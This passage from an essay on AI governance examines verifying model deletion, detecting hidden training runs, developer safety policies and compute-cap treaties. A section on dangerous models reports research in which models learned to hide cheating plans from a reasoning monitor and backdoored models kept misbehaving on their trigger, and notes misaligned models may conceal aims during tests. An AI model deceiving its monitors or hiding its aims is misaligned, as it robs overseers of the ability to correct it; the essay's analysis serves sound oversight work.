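A developer could also prove that its replacement is clean. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes that the developer give an inspector the data, code, settings and saved checkpoints, so the inspector can check whether this training history could have produced the final weights.

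The data itself determines the random seed in this scheme, so changing one document changes the starting weights and the order of all the others. This makes it very hard to invent a different dataset afterwards that leads to the same model. The inspector then takes a sample of documents from each stretch of training and checks whether the next checkpoint predicts them unusually well:

memorisation = average loss on unseen text − loss on the document

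Memorisation of a document should jump just after the model trains on it and then fade. If something looks wrong, the inspector repeats that stretch of training and compares the weights.

The scheme can catch a developer that switches to a checkpoint of the deleted model partway through a supposedly clean run. When the researchers joined two runs of a small GPT-2 model this way, the weights changed abruptly at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no memorization of the documents used before it.

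The new checks require about 1.3% of the original training computation, not counting any repeated stretches. For the main stage of Olmo 3, that would be about 12,700 chip-hours, or half a day on the full cluster. But the checks can miss small additions of undeclared data. The experiments added 5% or 50% to one stretch of training, whereas the forum posts make up only 1% of the data. The scheme also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, and the inspector needs access to confidential files and to hardware that can repeat part of the run.

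Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, deal with small additions by making the record during training. At every update, their program stores short codes for the data, the weights and the optimiser state in a signed chain, and it repeats a random 1% of updates to check them. If *k* updates used undeclared data and each has a probability *p* of being repeated, the probability that the repeats miss all of them is

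(1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* at 1%, the chance of escaping detection is 37% for 100 updates and less than 1% for 500. A developer that mixed the forum posts into the whole run would almost certainly be caught.

For a model with 2 billion weights on two chips, keeping the record made training up to 19% slower and used up to 11% more memory. If the slowdown were the same for Olmo 3 Think, the 51-day rebuild would take 61 days. Nobody has tested the method at that size, and the fast version assumes that the developer can't tamper with a disguised program running on its own machines. Repeating the updates is essential because an intact record doesn't prove that the computation ran as recorded, as *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) notes about a simpler training ledger.

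Cryptographers are working on zero-knowledge proofs, which would let a developer prove how it trained a model without revealing the data or weights. In a scheme that *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes, the developer first commits to a dataset and a model, proves that it trained the model on that dataset, and answers auditors' questions later. Proving every update is still very slow. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes up to a second per update for a model with 10 million weights, and the larger Olmo model has over 3,000 times as many. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids proving each update and proves only how the finished model performs on texts the auditor chooses. That could show how well the model predicts the forum posts, but not how the developer trained it.

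Even a perfect training history covers only one model, so the developer could train a clean replacement, document it fully, and still keep the old model on a disk. A regulator should ask for the replacement's history but be careful about who stores the deleted model's history, since it can help someone rebuild that model.

### Watching the chips

Training also leaves traces in computing use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that cloud companies already record how many chips a customer rents and for how long. If the developer owns its chips, an inspector could measure the electricity supplied to them.

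During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) present a program that follows this rhythm as it speeds up or slows down. On simulated data, it detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

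A developer can blur the rhythm by varying the amount of work in each step. The most effective version of this trick hid 73% of the five-minute periods, but the program still caught 87% of such runs within a day. In a small experiment, the trick also meant that the model needed 93% more computation to reach the same loss. At that rate, the main stage of Olmo 3's training would take 77 days instead of 40, giving the inspector more time to notice. The detection method hasn't been tried on a real data centre, and other work with a similar rhythm can trigger false alarms. A large battery between the meter and the chips could also hide the rhythm.

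Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a stricter approach on a real chip. The operator declares what the chip will do, the inspector records the electric current during that work, and a program flags any later current that doesn't match the recording. It caught all 188 periods of training hidden among the declared work, usually within a few seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The chip was idle for most of those hours, so the false-alarm rate in normal use is uncertain. At the same rate, a thousand chips with separate sensors would raise over 100 false alarms an hour. The operator can also prevent the program from detecting hidden training by secretly training while the inspector makes the reference recording.

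These methods suit a ban on all training better than a deletion order, because a developer that has deleted one model is usually free to train others, and the meter can't show which model the chips are working on. Kimpson's alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared. The inspector would need a list of every permitted run and would have to check that the computing used matches it.

A large developer could still hide a small rebuild. The main stage of Olmo 3's training took roughly 0.5% of the chip-hours estimated for GPT-4.5, and a company that trains models as large as GPT-4.5 could easily record that much computing as experiments. It would have less training to hide if it had kept the base model, and none if it had kept the final checkpoint.

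Reporting rules have a similar gap. The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Olmo 3's main training stage took about a tenth of that. The Commission would learn from a notice that a larger model exists, but not whether it was derived from a deleted one. A developer secretly breaking a deletion order is also unlikely to report the model, although not reporting it would be a second offence.

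### What regulators rely on now

For now, regulators mostly take the developer's word. The FTC's orders require sworn statements, and Clarifai told a member of Congress that its models were gone. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) found developers' claims about training data similarly general and impossible to verify. A sworn statement has some value, because lying in one is a crime and any employee who knows the truth can report it. A company that retrains a large model is more likely to be reported than one where a single engineer keeps a copy on a disk, because more employees would know.

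A regulator could make a deletion order easier to enforce by requiring the developer to hand over some evidence before deleting anything. Two blocks of weights from one layer would let the regulator test later models for inherited weights, and the training order of a few million passages would let it test those models through prompts. The passages should come from the lawful part of the data, so that the regulator doesn't store the forum posts it has ordered the developer to delete.

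## What does deletion achieve when the model itself is dangerous?

A model can be dangerous even if the developer had every right to the training data. It might be able to guide an amateur through making a pathogen, or it might be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developer didn't intend and perhaps hides them during tests. Deleting the weights changes how quickly the danger can return and who could bring it back, but it doesn't remove the danger for good if the training data and code survive.

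Suppose a model the size of Olmo 3 Think fails a safety test, and the developer deletes the weights and every checkpoint but keeps the data, code and logs. Nobody can run the model immediately, not even a hacker already inside the company's network. To get it back, a thief or the company's own managers would have to repeat the 51 days of training. The managers would have to approve about $2.5 million of computing, and anyone whose help they needed could object.

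A developer can stop customers from using a model without deleting it. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a proposal for handling incidents with AI models, urges developers to prepare to withdraw features or whole models quickly while limiting the harm to users. After a withdrawal, the weights are still on the developer's servers, and the developer must either restrict access to them or delete them.

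### Locking the weights away or deleting them

The table compares the two choices for the model above.

| | Weights locked away | Weights and checkpoints deleted, recipe kept |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model today | A few authorised people can | Nobody can |
| Theft of everything in storage | The thief needs only enough hardware to run the model | The thief needs a training cluster, a team and 51 days |
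| A change of mind by management | Approval and perhaps a few hours | Approval, $2.5 million and 51 days |
| Pressure from a government or new owner | It can demand the file | It has to demand a training run |
| The danger turns out to be exaggerated | The same model returns to service | Customers get a similar model after a delay |
| Research into the fault | Possible under supervision | Possible only with records and other models |

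Locking is better for research and for correcting a mistaken judgment. Deletion is better on the other points, but how much better depends on how secure the lock is. In October 2024, Anthropic described plans under which nobody would have permanent access to the weights of its more dangerous models. To get temporary access, an employee would have to give a reason, use a hardware security key and get a colleague's approval. The company also planned to use fake weights to catch intruders.

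Those plans were for models in daily use. A withdrawn model can be stored under much stricter security because hardly anyone needs access to it. The developer could encrypt the file, keep it on a disk with no network connection, and split the key between itself, a regulator and an outside laboratory so that none of them could open the file alone. Destroying the key would then have the same effect as deleting the file, provided no unencrypted copy survived. A developer that locks the weights away can therefore still delete them later, within minutes.

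The risk of theft adds up over time. If the chance of losing the file in any one year is *r*, then

chance of losing it within *T* years = 1 − (1 − *r*)^*T*

If a stored model has a 1% chance of being stolen each year, the chance that it is stolen within 20 years is 18%. But a stolen model does less additional harm once anyone can download one with the same capabilities. If open-weight developers catch up in four months, only a theft during those months gives the thief capabilities that aren't already available, and the chance of that is about 0.3%. If something keeps rivals from catching up, such as a treaty or a severe chip shortage, the risk keeps growing for as long as the copy is kept. Deleting a dangerous model is therefore most useful when nobody else is about to have one with the same capabilities.

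### The same recipe may reproduce the same fault

A fault that comes from the training data or from the way the developer rewarded the model will probably return if the developer simply trains again. The developer may then be tempted to keep retraining until a model passes the safety test. Let *f* be the share of runs that produce a faulty model and *s* the share of faulty models that the test catches. If every sound model passes, the chance that a model is faulty even though it passed is

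*f*(1 − *s*) ÷ [*f*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *f*)]

Suppose the recipe produces a faulty model nine times out of ten and the test catches 90% of faulty models. The developer will need about five runs on average to get a pass, and the model that passes will still have a 47% chance of being faulty. If the recipe always produces the fault, the developer will need ten runs on average, and the retraining will only have found a faulty model that the test doesn't catch.

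The test may also become less reliable with repeated use. In a 2025 experiment, OpenAI researchers penalised a model whenever a monitor detected plans to cheat in its written reasoning. The model learned to keep such plans out of its reasoning and went on cheating. Anthropic researchers had found something similar in 2024 with models they had trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Further training on prompts that exposed the behaviour stopped it on those prompts, but the models still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared. In both experiments, researchers kept training the same model, but a developer that starts from scratch and adjusts its training recipe after each failed test risks the same result, though more slowly.

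The developer can change the recipe before training again. If the changes reduce *f* from 90% to 20%, a model that passes the same test has only a 2.4% chance of being faulty. Sometimes the developer can guess what to change. If the model contains too much information about pathogens, the developer can remove the relevant documents from the training data. Researchers at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute tried this in 2025 on models with 6.9 billion weights. The filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology but about as well on everything else, and they resisted extensive attempts to train the knowledge back in. They could still use such information when someone put it in the prompt.

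Deception is harder to trace to a cause, and the files from the old run can help. If the fault appeared during training and then stayed, the developer can find when it appeared by testing the middle checkpoint, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. With 512 checkpoints, this takes nine tests. The developer can then look at what the model was learning at the time. But the checkpoints that help most with this search would also save a thief the most work.

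The developer can also use a sealed copy of the faulty model to check any new test. A test that misses a known fault is not good enough to approve the replacement. The developer rarely knows *s*, because it has few known faulty models. One copy can't give a reliable value for *s*, but without it the developer may have no real example. Researchers could deliberately build small models with a similar fault, which is safer, but nobody can be sure that the artificial fault works the same way.

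Transcripts and test results can replace some of this evidence. They show what the model did on the prompts people tried, but not what it would do on new ones or which internal calculations led to a lie.

The case for keeping a sealed copy is much stronger for a misaligned model than for one that can explain how to make a weapon. Researchers already understand the weapons problem fairly well, and a thief would want the ability that makes the model dangerous. A thief would gain little from a deceptive model with ordinary abilities, but researchers may learn a lot from it. A model with both problems is the hardest case. The developer could keep it sealed for a fixed period, study it on isolated machines and then destroy the key.

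### What developers have promised

Anthropic (2023) included deletion in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments on catastrophic risks. The company would test its models for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective computation. If a model turned out to have passed the next danger level before the required protections were ready, Anthropic would immediately lock down access to its weights. The chief executive, head of security and others would then decide whether the danger justified deleting the weights, and a detailed review would follow.

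The clause referred to "the weights" but not to checkpoints, training data or code. Anthropic could have read it to include checkpoints, since they contain weights, and its own reasoning supports that reading. Anthropic assumed that someone with the weights could remove a model's refusals for less than 1% of the training cost, so it counted a model as dangerous if it was dangerous at any stage of training. By that standard, a base model is as much of a problem as the finished assistant. Anthropic planned to keep its training methods and settings, but promised to restrict knowledge of them to employees who needed it, so that they wouldn't help others build dangerous models.

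Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, Anthropic would delete a model's weights only as a last resort, when the model needed better protection against theft than the company could provide. It would first try temporary measures, such as moving the weights to an isolated network, and it expected that deletion would rarely be necessary. If the problem was misuse by customers, Anthropic would withdraw the model and could bring it back once the safeguards were ready.

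This version also covered retraining. Anthropic committed not to train another model with comparable or greater capabilities until its security was good enough, and to monitor models during pretraining and pause if one came close. It could therefore keep the training data and code without defeating the purpose of the deletion. But the commitment bound only Anthropic, so it would not have stopped someone who stole the data and code from retraining the model.

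Anthropic dropped these commitments when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from July, contains no promise to delete weights, checkpoints or data. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company originally promised to pause whenever it couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next level. It now promises to delay development only in certain circumstances, for example if it has a clear lead in building a highly capable model and can't make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

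Anthropic said it made the change because the risk to society depends on all the leading developers. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while the others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The same argument also applies against deleting a model whose capabilities rivals will soon have. It is much weaker for a model with an unusual fault, since a rival's ability to build a good model doesn't justify keeping a faulty one that could be stolen.

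Anthropic's current policy may increase what survives a deletion. The company plans to keep logs of all critical AI development work to look for security threats, suspicious behaviour and training that doesn't match its stated aims. These logs would help investigators find the cause of a fault, but they would also help anyone trying to repeat the training. Anthropic has separately promised to preserve the weights of released models, which is also a reason not to delete them.

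Meta's framework, published in February 2025, calls for restricting access to a dangerous model rather than deleting it. If a model reached the highest risk level and Meta couldn't reduce the danger, the company would stop development and limit access to a small number of experts.

### Limits on chips, training runs and research

A government that doesn't want to rely on such promises could restrict what a developer needs for retraining. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is a draft moratorium on dangerous AI development that combines ideas from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a much more detailed draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They think AI far more capable than humans could cause human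 extinction, and want a coalition led by the United States and China to prevent anyone from building it until doing so is safe.

The draft has no general requirement to delete existing models. People could go on using them, partly because many have public weights that nobody can recall. The limits apply to further training:

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
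| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors approve |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips | Allowed only in a declared, monitored facility |
| Research on more efficient general-purpose training or better AI chips | Restricted, and in some cases banned |

The developer would have to show inspectors all its code and data before a monitored training run, and hand over checkpoints on request during the run. If a model showed worrying abilities, the inspectors' organisation could halt the training.

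Limits like these could prevent a developer from retraining a model it has deleted. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token. Olmo 3 has 32 billion weights, and its main training stage used 5.5 trillion tokens, so that stage took 6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion, or about 1.06 × 10²⁴ operations, which is just over the cap. If the developer had deleted the model and all its checkpoints, it could not lawfully repeat the run.

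But it also matters which files survive. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s could do 10²² operations in 7.3 days, so someone breaking the rules on a cluster too small for monitoring would need over two years to repeat the main stage of training. With a checkpoint from 95% of the way through, the same person could finish in about 39 days. Stored answers would make the limits even easier to evade. Training a 32-billion-weight student model on 4 billion tokens of a deleted model's answers takes less than 10²¹ operations, which is about 13 hours on the same chips and well below the level that anyone has to report. A government that relied on limits of this kind would therefore still want a dangerous model's late checkpoints and stored answers deleted.

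The most controversial part is the restriction on research. Scher and colleagues concede that such restrictions are normally a bad idea but argue that a cap on computation can't last without them. They assume that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, it would take less than four years before a model as capable as GPT-5, which Epoch AI speculatively estimates took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, could be trained under the cap. The draft would therefore forbid people to publish, teach or fund prohibited research, and governments would monitor the employment of researchers who had worked on it. This is the only proposal here that addresses know-how, and it can only discourage people from using what they know.

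The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the amount of computation is a poor guide to risk because the relationship between computation and capability keeps changing. Scher's team would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but says that nobody can confidently predict them before training. That is a fair defence of a temporary limit on computation, but such a limit doesn't help with a dangerous model that someone trains using little computation.

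Another objection is that monitored chips, tracked researchers and central control would help authoritarian governments. Scher's team replies that the present course is worse, because whoever first controls a superhuman AI might gain unrivalled power. Anyone who doubts that such a system is near will find this unconvincing. The draft also permits sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres, so a false alarm could do great harm. The team admits that there was no political will for the agreement in 2025.

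The draft works best if governments adopt it before anyone has trained a dangerous model. Scher's team acknowledges that limits on training are not enough if a model can already cause a catastrophe just by running, or can do much of the work of AI research, and that governments must then also control its use. In August 2025 the team judged that existing models were not obviously that capable. Since then, Claude Opus 5.5 has outperformed the best of the recruited experts at choosing AI experiments, which makes that judgment doubtful. Deleting every copy of such a model's weights would prevent people from running it, which limits on training can't do.

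### What a delay is worth

Arms control negotiators have judged the value of a delay by comparing it with the time other countries need to respond. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran kept its scientists and their knowledge of uranium enrichment but accepted limits on its centrifuges and its stock of uranium. American officials estimated that Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, was two to three months before the agreement. The limits were meant to keep it at a year or more for at least a decade.

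For AI, Scher's team defines breakout time as the time from starting to build a superintelligence to succeeding. The same idea works for a deleted model. A delay gives outsiders a chance to intervene if

reconstruction time > time to notice + time to decide and act

Under the draft agreement, a country accused of a violation would have five days to explain itself, and would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the governing council calling for an inspection. Those steps would take six days, plus the time needed to notice the violation and get the council's agreement. A developer that had locked the weights away could have the model running within hours. One that had kept the base model would need nine days to rebuild Olmo 3 Think, leaving very little margin. One that had only the data and code would need 51 days, enough time for an inspection and perhaps for sanctions or a court order.

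Scher's team considered whether the world should also destroy its AI chips. A country might then need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure. The team decided the extra time wasn't clearly worth losing the benefits of existing AI, as long as inspectors could track the chips.

Iran's case also shows how a delay can disappear. The agreement put most of the surplus centrifuges into monitored storage instead of destroying them. The United States withdrew in 2018, Iran began to exceed the limits a year later, and by February 2023 a senior Pentagon official put the breakout time at about 12 days. Critics had warned that the breakout estimates assumed Iran would use its known facilities. A secret enrichment plant would have made those estimates meaningless, and a hidden copy of a deleted model's weights would do the same to estimates of how long it would take to rebuild the model.

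The dispute over smallpox is closer to the choice between locking up a model's weights and deleting them. After the disease was eradicated, two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, kept the last known stocks of the virus. The World Health Organization planned to have the stocks destroyed once scientists had sequenced the virus's genome, initially by the end of 1993. Scientists published complete sequences around that time, but member states kept postponing the destruction, and the laboratories still had their stocks decades later.

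Supporters of destroying the smallpox stocks argued that an accident or theft could bring the disease back, and that the published genetic sequence preserved most of what scientists needed. Their opponents wanted live virus for testing drugs and vaccines, and doubted that the two official stocks were the only ones. In 2014, workers at a US government site found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room, two of which contained live virus. In a 2018 paper, a Canadian team described building horsepox, a related virus, from mail-order DNA for about $100,000. Destroying the stocks would no longer permanently prevent people from obtaining smallpox, though anyone trying to recreate it would still need skill, equipment and time.

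Publishing the smallpox genome made destroying the remaining virus stocks easier to accept but less effective, because a laboratory could use the sequence to recreate the virus. Keeping a model's training data and code does the same for deleting its weights. But the genome specifies the virus exactly, so in that respect it is more like a copy of the weights than like the data and code. A developer that trains again gets a different model, which may or may not have the old one's fault.
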